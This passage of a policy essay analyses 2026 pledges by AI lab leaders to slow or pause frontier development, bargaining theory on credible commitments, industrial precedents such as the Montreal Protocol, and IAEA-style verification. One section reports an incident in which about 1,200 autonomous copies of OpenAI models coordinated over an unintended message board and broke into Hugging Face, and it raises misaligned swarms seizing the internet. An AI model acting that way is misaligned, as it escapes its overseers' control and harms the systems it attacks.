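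Hassabis and Amodei also appeared on a panel there, and both said they would like more time. But Amodei said that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He argued that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident the two of them could work something out.

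Later that month, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop without a way to enforce an agreement. He did allow that if export controls held authoritarian countries back for a few years, democracies could slow down slightly and use the extra time to build AI more carefully.

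So Amodei's promise to slow down substantially if China did too meant little in January, when he thought that China never would.

### June 2026: an option to pause

Anthropic was more hopeful in its June post on AI that builds itself. It wanted the world to be able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development, and it promised to help build the systems that a credible pause would need. These would let developers check that others around the world had stopped and that nobody was secretly using the pause to get ahead. If such systems existed, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

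The pledge applies only if someone first builds a way to verify a slowdown and rivals then slow down. Until verification is possible, Anthropic is committed only to working on it. The post called this harder than arms control because a company can hide a training run far more easily than a government can hide a missile silo. As proof that such checks are possible, it cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, under which the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped a whole class of missiles and inspected each other's sites. But it said such arrangements took decades to build, and "we don't have that long".

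The wording leaves other gaps. "We expect that we would" is a forecast, so the company could act differently without breaking its word. It is also unclear which developers count as "at or near the frontier". If only the American leaders do, a deal among a handful of companies could bring the pledge into effect, but if Chinese developers such as Moonshot also count, that would take an international agreement. The post suggests the broader reading, since it says that a meaningful pause would require several laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions.

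In the same post, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause must specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates", but it specified none of the three. That is understandable in an invitation to negotiate, because no single company can set terms for the others. Still, as of June, Anthropic had stated a willingness to slow down but had not yet made an offer that a rival could accept.

### September 2026: why Amodei changed his mind

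In his essay of 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about a slowdown. One was his fear that recursive self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand and control AI. He wrote that companies must pursue such self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

His other reason was that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later counted roughly 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on their own. According to *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* (Vonk, 2026), these agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had meant them to use, and about 700 had joined the attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm, just as badly misaligned, could take over the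 entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents, and he wanted every frontier developer to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it.

He also explained why he had not supported the 2023 call for a pause. He wrote that it was unclear then what anyone would do with the extra time. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so studying the dangers of misaligned AI on them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 showed many of the failures that researchers wanted to understand. He thought alignment research could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gained even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

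The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thought slowing down was the wrong remedy. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Amodei wanted to slow to about 50, he argued, when the safe thing was to stop. The comparison is fair if nobody can tell where the edge is. Amodei was betting that researchers could find it on the way, which is why he put so much weight on how they would use the time.

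### Three steps, one commitment

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like that of employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
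3. The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China's.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) pointed out that the essay was otherwise a personal one. The limits on progress were therefore a proposal from Amodei to other people. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) called the measures modest, which they were, and described the essay as the first time that a laboratory had committed itself to unilateral measures. It was not the first, because until February Anthropic had promised to pause entirely on its own.

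Embedded evaluators could give rivals an outside judge of whether a company was keeping its word, though they do not slow a company down by themselves. Nearly every other pledge is weaker because it lacks such a judge. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because a government backs them with serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic could report a broken promise but could not penalize the company for it.

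### A slowdown no longer than the lead

Amodei also wrote that any slowdown within democracies is "limited by the lead" that American companies have over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party, a phrase that Shultz (2026) quoted and criticized in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If American companies slowed by more than that lead, Amodei argued, the Chinese projects would pull ahead. Those projects would then run the risks of misalignment that American companies were trying to prevent or, if they avoided those risks, be able to dominate democracies militarily.

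This limit allows American companies a total delay equal to their lead. Suppose they are six months ahead of Chinese companies, and the Chinese companies keep advancing at the Americans' former pace. If the Americans slow to three-quarters of that pace, they make 18 months' worth of progress in 24 months, and the Chinese draw level. If they slow to half, the Chinese draw level after 12 months. Either way, the Americans end up six months behind where they would have been.

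Amodei wanted an extra year or two for alignment research. Democracies could gain that much time on their own only if they led China by a year or two, and a Chinese model that nearly equaled theirs in July suggests that they did not. They could get more time by lengthening their lead or by reaching an agreement with China. To lengthen the lead, Amodei asked Washington "to not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China", Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

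The limit may be looser than the calculation implies. Some Chinese developers train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, so an American slowdown might slow them as well, though nobody knows by how much. It is also unclear how to measure the lead, and a company that wants to keep going can choose the measure on which its lead looks smallest. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agreed that the United States could not stop while China continued, but asked what it was supposed to lead in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other had more AI in its factories, and an American company could hold first place in September and lose it in October.

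### The ladder of agreements with China

Amodei described a series of possible deals with China, from modest to ambitious. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) outlined the main ones.

The easiest agreement would ban "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as making biological weapons or letting users make them. The condition that rivals do the same could well be met, because an engineered disease would threaten both countries and neither would gain much by breaking the ban while the other kept it. Even Shultz, who disliked Amodei's tone towards China, thought the two governments could probably sign such a treaty. The details are harder, because many Chinese developers publish their models for anyone to download, and users can then remove the safeguards. But a company could keep this promise fully without slowing its development of more capable models.

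The next step up is testing models before release, possibly through a global standards body, for dangers such as those in cybersecurity and biology. This also looks achievable, though it would take longer. Each country could run the tests at home and share the results, and a developer would lose a few weeks of sales. The two governments would still have to agree on what counts as a failure and trust each other's results. As with the body Hassabis proposed, the tests would delay a model's release but wouldn't stop the company from using it internally to build the next one.

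A "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be the first of these agreements to slow development itself. Amodei wrote that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" and could make everyone much safer. He compared the idea to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

A cap on missiles lets the weaker side build up to the same number, but an equal speed limit on AI development preserves whatever gap already exists. If China were six months behind when it signed, it would still be about six months behind years later. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), by Salib and Simon Goldstein, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In their view, the United States would have to threaten to hold back China's progress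 through trade to reach a deal both sides could accept. China might accept a ceiling on capability more readily, since the country behind could catch up before both had to wait.

American companies would find equality with China hard to accept. In a paper on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic wrote that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead" in developing AI. If Anthropic will slow down only when China does, and only while America stays ahead, China would have to agree to stay behind. That condition is nearly impossible to meet, though it would be easier if the Chinese government feared losing control of AI more than coming second, or if the deal gave it something else it wanted, such as chips.

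The easiest agreements on the ladder do not slow anybody down, and Amodei thought the one that would was the least likely. The easier ones might still help indirectly. Officials who have learned to run joint tests and have seen a small promise kept may be readier to try a larger one, and each side would also learn something about how the other behaves.

### What Altman and Musk offered in reply

Other company leaders responded within days. Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right", according to Gibson, and repeated his view that AGI is a greater danger to humanity than nuclear weapons. He didn't say what he would do, under what conditions or for how long, so he made no testable pledge.

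Altman went further, telling employees that OpenAI was considering slowing its development of AI. The week before, the company had delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards. ABC News reported that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would adopt them too. He also welcomed a federal framework of safety standards, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for a new law or an exemption from competition law to address safety.

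That last remark matters because Amodei had made coordination among companies depend partly on government support. By Altman's account, much could start without it. But Altman was talking about safety work in general, and a company that is "considering" a slowdown has promised only to think about one. In an assurance game, two such statements may still move both companies toward slowing down, but they give each company little evidence of what the other will do.

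### December 2026: back a pause, but expect none

On 30 November, in the second part of his essay, Amodei rejected a pause but made an unusual promise. He wrote that he believed AI could be built safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The promise does not depend on what rivals or China do. But to trigger it, Anthropic would have to conclude that building AI safely was impossible, not just that its next model was too dangerous. Anthropic itself would decide whether that condition had been met.

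Six days later, Anthropic's CEO wrote on X that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China. He put the chances of China joining at "very low", then added "but we should try", according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that the pause would also have to be verifiable.

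These statements conflict less than they seem to. Amodei thought a pause by democracies alone would be undesirable because authoritarian states would get ahead, and that a global pause would be desirable but was very unlikely. He told readers to expect a slowdown without a joint pause. Democracies would adopt controls, including security and export measures that hold China back, while China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. Each side would slow down for its own reasons, so no one's pledge would have to take effect.

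| Pledge | Condition | Who judges | Action | Duration | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI first | OpenAI | Stop competing and help the rival | Not stated | None stated |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | May lower its own safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Not stated | Does not apply, since it is a permission |
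| Anthropic's policy, from February 2026 | Anthropic leads and the risk of catastrophe is significant | Anthropic's leaders | Delay development | At most, while it leads | None stated |
| Hassabis, January 2026 | Every company and country pauses | Not stated | Support a pause | Not stated | None stated |
| Anthropic's post, June 2026 | Means of checking exist, and other frontier developers verifiably slow down | Not stated | Slow down or pause | "Temporarily" | None stated |
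| Amodei's limits within democracies, September 2026 | Companies coordinate, with government support | Evaluators could check | Limit the rate of progress | Until the lead over China runs out | None stated |
| Altman, September 2026 | None stated | OpenAI | Consider slowing down | Not stated | None stated |
| Amodei, December 2026 | A verifiable global pause that includes China | Not stated | Support a pause | Not stated | None stated |

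A company that broke one of these pledges would lose some trust among its employees and customers, even if no document mentions that consequence. Anthropic's experience suggests that a company can withstand this loss. In February, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone, and investors still bought its shares when it went public in November. But it had changed the policy openly, and might have lost more trust if it had broken the promise in secret.

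How often a pledge would restrain a company depends first on how likely its condition is to be met. Amodei called the chance that China would join a verifiable pause "very low" but gave no figure. If it were 5%, a company that always kept its word would have to pause in one case out of twenty. A sincere offer could raise that chance, because Beijing might join a pause if it believed American companies would respect it. But Chinese officials would have to trust an offer from someone who had publicly said he did not expect them to accept it.

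## Can asking for a treaty bind the company that asks?

A rival has little reason to trust a company's promise to slow down if the company can break it without consequence. The company could make its promise more credible by arranging to face a penalty if it breaks its word, which political scientists call hand-tying. Calling for a treaty does not do this by itself, but if the call helps bring about a law that the company then has to obey, as it might, the company will have tied its own hands indirectly.

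### Gaining by giving up a choice

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1956) imagined a man who wants to buy a house for $16,000 but values it at $20,000. The seller knows this and expects him to give in, so insisting on the lower price achieves little. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will not pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000, which is more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. If the seller knows about the bet, he must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

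The tactic can go wrong. The seller might pay the third person to cancel the bet, or might already have made a similar bet never to sell below $19,000, which would make a sale impossible. A refusal to pause unless China does carries the same risk. If American companies could not pause alone, Beijing would have to choose between joining them and having no pause. But if Chinese leaders were equally unable to accept second place, neither side could pause.

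A company that promises to slow down has to convince its rival that it will hold back even when racing would benefit it. Schelling pointed out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign a contract, because nobody could hold it to its word. He added that companies may be unable to make a price agreement at all if the law will not enforce it. Competition law creates the same obstacle for AI companies that want to agree to slow down. A law that limited all of them would assure each company that the others will hold back, which a private contract cannot do.

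Schelling also argued that a commitment should leave as little as possible to later judgment, because visible loopholes weaken it. He added that it should refer to something people can observe, even if that is not what they care about. An employer pays a salesman commission on his sales because nobody can measure his effort. For the same reason, a limit on the compute used to train AI models may be more credible than a limit on their capability.

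In his example of a promise that failed this test, American officials said in 1950 that they would give more aid to European countries with sound economic policies and less to the others. They had not decided how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked whether a country had gained or lost. A company's promise to slow down has the same problem unless someone has recorded how fast the company would otherwise have gone.

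Where trust is low, Schelling recommended dividing a large promise into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross, whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money. If they take turns giving $10,000, neither risks more than that at a time, and each has a reason to continue. AI developers could try this with short delays. For example, each could hold back a model for two weeks and check that the others had done the same. This works only if one broken promise does limited damage. If a few weeks of self-improving AI could produce a lasting lead, even the last short delay would be dangerous for a company that kept its promise.

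### Paying now or paying later

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, compared two ways national leaders can show that they mean what they say. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if he or she fails to follow through, usually punishment by people at home. A leader sinks costs by spending resources at the start, for example on mobilizing troops, and cannot recover them whatever happens. In Fearon's model of a crisis, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Fearon acknowledged that real leaders do not always behave as the model predicts.

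The two signals work differently for a company that promises restraint. In the earlier examples, a company got 4 if both sides slowed down, 2 if both raced, and either 3 or 5 if it raced alone. Call a company that gets 3 for racing alone sincere, because it would rather slow down with its rival, and one that gets 5 an opportunist. Suppose the rival will slow down once it trusts the company.

Winning the rival's trust raises a sincere company's payoff from 2 to 4 and an opportunist's from 2 to 5. An opportunist would therefore pay at least as much for that trust as a sincere company would, so spending money just to look serious doesn't show that a company is sincere here.

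Now suppose the company arranges to lose 1.5 if it races after its rival has slowed down. Like the penalties in the earlier example, this makes slowing down the better choice even for an opportunist, with a payoff of 4 instead of 3.5. The rival no longer has to work out which kind of company it is dealing with, which is the main advantage of tying hands over sinking costs when a company promises restraint. Some spending both sinks costs and ties hands. A company that builds its data centers so that inspectors can monitor them spends money up front and makes it harder for itself to cheat later.

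In an experiment with members of the Israeli parliament, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) found that both kinds of signal affected how resolved the members thought a foreign state was. How much they believed the signals varied considerably with their outlook on foreign policy, but not with their political or military experience. The experiment was about resolve, and a promise to hold back may be harder to believe. Still, it suggests that two officials in Beijing could read the same American pledge very differently.

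Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, doubts that states often make commitments they can't easily escape. He argues that leaders keep their commitments flexible because they fear being drawn into the wrong war. The AI pledges fit this pattern, since phrases such as "when needed" leave a company a way out if it finds that a rival is cheating or that the danger is smaller than it had feared. If Reiter is right, companies are unlikely to bind themselves tightly by choice, and asking for a treaty will restrain them only if it leads someone else to bind them.

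### From an appeal to a law

An appeal for a treaty first affects domestic politics. A senator who opposes limits on AI because they would hurt American industry has a weaker argument when the industry itself is asking for them. Putnam expected the groups with the most at stake to have special influence over whether an agreement is approved, so it should matter more when AI companies switch sides than when a group with little to lose does.

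The appeal can also make doing nothing look worse. People who vote on an agreement can only accept or reject it, so they compare it with having no agreement, not with their preferred one. The more they fear having no agreement, the more agreements they will accept. A warning of catastrophe from the head of an AI company may therefore widen the American win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home, even among people who dislike the company's own proposals.

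The government then has to negotiate, and foreign pressure can help the people at home who already want a deal, as it did at the Bonn summit. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, acted as if other countries were forcing him to stimulate the economy, which he privately wanted to do. American officials sometimes asked foreign governments to press Washington harder to cut its oil imports. Germany and Japan enacted their parts of the bargain more than six months before President Carter acted on oil prices. Carter could have done nothing in return, but his promise at Bonn was central to the argument inside his administration, and he kept it.

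Putnam called this effect reverberation, in which a message from abroad changes minds at home or encourages a minority that was losing. An American official who favored limits on AI could use a serious Chinese offer this way. But Putnam thought reverberation was more likely between countries with close relations, and probably more common in economic talks than in military ones. The United States and China don't have close relations, and AI talks between them would be partly military, so Chinese pressure might even help the opponents of a deal.

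A negotiator can also offer something that no domestic vote could produce. If most legislators oppose a limit on AI but some would accept it in return for better access to a foreign market, an international deal can supply that access and win their votes without changing anyone's mind about AI. Putnam thought linking issues this way helped make the Bonn agreement possible, since faster growth abroad meant more American exports.

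The agreement then needs approval, and 34 senators can block a formal treaty. A president can make some international agreements without a Senate vote, but either way Congress usually has to pass a law before the government can penalize a private company for breaking the terms. An agency then writes the detailed rules and checks whether companies obey them. *International Institutions* (Martin, 2010) distinguishes between institutions that commit governments and institutions that serve as costly signals of their intentions. A treaty that only signaled America's intentions would change little for an AI company, which is bound when an official can fine it or make it stop.

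### Where the route can break

Companies don't negotiate or ratify treaties, so a company can sincerely ask for one and get nothing. In the trade talks of the 1960s, American negotiators made foreign governments a real promise to abolish the American Selling Price, a customs rule that protected makers of certain chemicals. They could not keep it because Congress refused to approve the change.

An insincere company can ask for a treaty almost as easily as a sincere one, because asking costs so little. Suppose a law would cost a company $10 billion, and the company's appeal raises the chance of that law from 4% to 5%. The appeal then costs the company $100 million on average, and the company might earn more than that in goodwill from customers, employees and officials, even if it doesn't want the law to pass. An appeal is better evidence of sincerity when a law is close to passing and the company's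 support could decide the vote. If the same appeal raised the chance from 40% to 60%, it would cost the company $2 billion on average.

A company can also support a treaty in general while resisting each of its clauses. In the 1970s, Congress created private-sector committees to advise American trade negotiators, partly so that businesses would understand the consequences of their demands and accept the final deal. Such access can widen the win-set, the range of deals that could win approval at home, but a company can use it to narrow that range, for example by asking for a threshold just above its own next model.

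China's expected refusal makes a company's promise even harder to test. The company can tell people at home that it would gladly accept limits but Beijing would never agree, much as a negotiator can blame a refusal on opposition at home. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether China is the obstacle unless someone makes it a serious offer. Meanwhile, legislators who could have passed a domestic rule may decide to wait for the treaty, which would leave the company freer than it was before the appeal.

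Three earlier industries came to support international rules on their own conduct. Each case shows what it took to turn that support into an enforceable rule.

### DuPont changes sides

DuPont was the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. In 1974, two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) recounts that DuPont helped pay for research and asked the government to wait two or three years before acting. The company warned that CFCs supported 200,000 American jobs. It also pledged to stop production "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment".

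In the late 1970s, before DuPont had decided that the research was credible, the United States phased out most CFCs in aerosols, while European governments let their own companies carry on. DuPont and other American makers lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the unilateral ban. It also left them with too many factories, which kept prices low for years. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize a lobbying group against them.

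In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's own scientists concluded the next year that growing CFC production would cause significant damage. The company's environmental manager for CFCs and the head of the lobbying group also believed strict American rules were coming unless the industry acted first. In September 1986, DuPont announced that it supported an international agreement to limit CFC emissions. It argued that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective", and wanted any further American rules to be consistent with the agreement. It still saw no immediate danger in current emissions and asked for a limit on them, not a cut.

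This was close to what AI companies now ask for, but DuPont had substitutes to sell if CFCs were limited. It had spent about $70 million on research into them in the late 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). In 1980 it patented a way to make HFC-134a, which Dialogue Earth called the leading alternative to CFCs. The substitutes were expected to cost five to ten times as much as the main CFCs, so few customers would buy them while CFCs remained available. They were also harder to make, which meant fewer competitors. A limit on CFCs would make a barely profitable business more profitable. Greenpeace's *Du Pont* described this as a long-standing plan to control the market for replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe also gave weight to the ozone hole and the threat of domestic rules. Those pressures better explain why the company moved in 1986, after knowing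 about possible substitutes for years.

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in September 1987, did bind DuPont. It required a 50% cut in CFC production by 2000. DuPont had wanted a transition of 20 or 30 years, while the EPA wanted to end production within ten. The company accepted the treaty partly because it preferred a weaker international rule to a stricter American one. Its French competitor Atochem opposed the treaty until negotiations ended, but Falkner found that the chemical industry then took real steps to carry it out. DuPont alone committed more than $30 million to substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989.

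After that, governments went further than DuPont had planned. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later moved its deadline to the end of 1995. Congress taxed the extra profits that CFC makers earned as supplies shrank. It also limited HCFCs, substitutes that DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40% of future demand. Electronics makers, DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC customers, switched to cleaning methods that needed none of its chemicals.

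DuPont resisted only some of this. In March 1988, within a week of a major scientific report, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, its CFC chief, Joseph Glas, then called on all countries to speed up ratification. In 1991, DuPont executives encouraged the EPA to move faster. A quick end to CFCs suited the company once it had invested in substitutes.

But DuPont does seem to have bound itself in one way. In 1986 it said that substitutes could be available in volume in roughly five years if governments provided the right incentives. Maxwell and Briscoe found that this admission greatly strengthened the case for ending CFC production. DuPont was asking for something much milder when it made the admission, and could not take it back.

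The industry repeated the pattern when HFCs, one of the replacements for CFCs, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. Honeywell and DuPont were among the strongest supporters of the international limits on HFCs that governments agreed to in 2016. *Chemical Companies on Board With International Coolant Limits* (2016) attributed their support to a wish to hold back cheaper competition, sell newer alternatives, or both.

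### Exporters who were already forbidden to bribe

American exporters supported an international ban on bribery after twenty years under a national one. In the mid-1970s, more than 400 American companies admitted to making over $300 million in questionable payments abroad. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, which made it a crime to bribe foreign officials for business.

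Many companies then lobbied to weaken the law. They complained that European rivals could still pay bribes, and German and French companies could deduct them from their taxes. In a 1981 survey by Congress's audit agency, about three in ten companies with foreign business said they had lost sales because of the law. In 1988, Congress kept the ban but softened parts of it, and asked the president to seek a matching agreement through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

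American companies already had to follow the rule, so they now had a reason to support a treaty that would make their competitors follow it too. In 1997 more than 30 countries signed the OECD convention against bribery, which required each of them to make foreign bribery a crime. Congress amended American law to match it the following year. This added little for companies that the 1977 act already covered, and the treaty mattered more for their competitors. In 2008 the German company Siemens agreed to pay about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities over bribes around the world.

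The treaty did not make enforcement permanent. In February 2025, 26 years after the convention took effect, President Trump paused enforcement of the 1977 act over the old complaint that it put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign competitors. The Justice Department resumed enforcement in June with narrower priorities.

The bribery case is the clearest example of a company-backed treaty that reached foreign competitors. But the American companies asked for it because Congress had already bound them by law, against the wishes of many of them. Their request was not what bound them.

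### A ban on something the industry did not sell

In 1925, governments drew up the Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons in war. The American chemical industry, which later defended a treaty of this kind, joined the army's Chemical Warfare Service in opposing the protocol. The Senate shelved it the next year, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975.

In the 1980s, while governments were negotiating a wider ban on making and storing chemical weapons, Iraq was using poison gas, some of it made with chemicals from Western suppliers. Chemical companies did not want the public to connect them with it, and they also feared that inspectors would learn their trade secrets. The Chemical Manufacturers Association decided to help design the inspections instead of opposing them, and in 1989 an American plant hosted a trial inspection. The next year, two American companies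 refused to sell the army an ingredient for nerve gas weapons.

The industry also stood to lose export sales. The Chemical Weapons Convention restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that did not join, and the association estimated that this could cost American companies up to $600 million a year if the Senate rejected the treaty. Opponents argued that countries such as Iraq, Libya and North Korea had not signed and would keep their weapons. The Senate approved the treaty in April 1997, by 74 votes to 26.

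The rule had legal force. Congress passed a law to carry it out in 1998, and international inspections of American industrial plants began in 2000. However, even after ratification, Congress created loopholes by allowing the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barring inspectors from sending chemical samples abroad for testing.

The companies had to declare what they made and admit inspectors, but they could go on selling almost all the same products. Their support shows that an industry can accept intrusive checks when it has helped design them and would lose sales without them. It is much weaker evidence that companies would accept a treaty that slowed their main business.

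### Which of these conditions hold for AI?

| Condition | CFCs | Bribery | Chemical weapons | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A domestic rule came first | Yes, for aerosols, with more expected | Yes, for twenty years | No comparable rule for the industry | No American law limits the speed of development |
| Companies could earn money another way | Yes, from dearer substitutes | Yes, by competing without bribes | Yes, from the same chemicals | Only from present models and slower improvements |
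| The rule left their main business intact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| The treaty would reach foreign rivals | Yes | Yes, but enforcement varied | Mostly | Only if China joined |

The United States had already restricted CFCs and bribery at home before American companies backed treaties on them. No AI company has lost a fifth of its market because Washington made it slow down while foreign rivals kept going, so none has DuPont's reason to want those rivals bound by a treaty. A credible threat of domestic rules might be enough to win AI companies' support, since DuPont changed sides when it expected more such rules. The threat could also reveal which companies are sincere, because a company that wanted limits all along would have less reason to fight them.

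DuPont could sell a different coolant once CFCs were banned, but a frontier AI developer has no safer product that customers would start buying if stronger models were illegal. It could still benefit from a slowdown that applied to everyone, because it would earn money from its present models for longer and spend less on training the next ones. A cap on CFC production might have helped producers in a similar way, by holding up prices. These benefits would give the leading companies a selfish reason to keep such an agreement, and regulators a reason to watch for a cartel. But investors have valued these companies in the expectation of rapid growth, so a long slowdown could cost the companies more than it saved.

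The CFC makers had another advantage that AI companies lack. Coolant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so most people barely noticed when coolant became more expensive. A limit on AI could affect every business that expects better models, as well as the armed forces of both countries, so more groups would have a reason to oppose the agreement when it came up for approval at home.

There were fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers, and there are also few frontier AI developers. A handful of companies can coordinate more easily than hundreds, if the law allows it. The companies also know more about the technology than governments do. Falkner found that governments never seriously considered running their own research programs to find substitutes for CFCs, so the companies shaped what officials believed was possible. AI developers have similar influence over what officials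 think a slowdown would involve, and could use it to make one look easier or harder than it would be.

That influence can also work against the companies, as it did against DuPont. Anthropic has conceded that one laboratory could pause immediately, and other developers have described accidents with their own models and endorsed work on tools to slow the technology. They made these statements while asking for international action, but a legislator can quote them to support a domestic law. The companies would then find it hard to argue that slowing down was impossible or that there was nothing to fear, though they could still object that China would not follow.

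## Could an agency modelled on nuclear oversight verify a slowdown?

If a law or treaty limited AI development, an agency like the IAEA could probably already partly verify that companies were obeying it. Inspectors could track most new advanced chips because only a few factories make them, and the largest data centers are hard to hide. But companies also improve their models by finding better methods, which inspectors who only count chips would miss. The agency would also need people inside the companies, and rival governments would have to believe their reports.

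### From the Baruch Plan to the IAEA

In June 1946, the American envoy Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan to control nuclear technology. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous operation, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. It would punish countries that broke the rules, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

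Baruch's plan would have required Moscow to admit inspectors and forgo a bomb while Washington still had some. The Soviet Union would not surrender its veto, and it wanted the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check Soviet laboratories. Neither side would go first, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. An American offer to slow AI only while the United States stays ahead raises a similar difficulty.

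The agency eventually created, the IAEA, was far more modest. President Eisenhower proposed it in 1953, and its Statute took effect in 1957. Its job was to help countries use nuclear energy peacefully and check that they did not use that help for military purposes. It had no authority over a country's own nuclear program unless the country agreed. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and suggests that an AI agency could also start small and grow.

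The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, gave the agency much more to inspect. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China), promised to pursue disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology with countries that complied. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Klein and Patrick examined this exchange as a model for AI. An AI treaty would also need to offer countries something for accepting limits, such as chips or access to the best models.

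### How inspectors account for plutonium

IAEA safeguards work much like a financial audit. A country declares how much nuclear material it has at each site, and inspectors check its records against their own measurements. If a plant starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships out 30 kg, it should have 110 kg. If inspectors find only 109 kg, they have to explain the missing kilogram.

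The agency judges such gaps against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. If a large plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it only to within 1%, the error could be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. The agency therefore also uses seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved material between inspections.

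*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses a distinction from the IAEA, which checks both whether a country's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Material accounting mainly helps check correctness. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret weapons program while accepting safeguards on its declared sites.

The agency responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which countries declare more of their nuclear activities and let inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors may also take swabs and soil samples, which can reveal traces of hidden nuclear work. More than 140 countries have adopted the protocol, but it is voluntary.

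### What the IAEA cannot do

When the agency's governing board finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. Those five members are also the countries that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that the agency, by design, cannot compel sovereign states to act.

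In North Korea, nuclear safeguards gave warning of a weapons program but did not stop it. In 1992, inspectors' measurements did not match what the country had declared about its plutonium. It refused them access to two further sites, and the International Atomic Energy Agency's board referred it to the Security Council the next year. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

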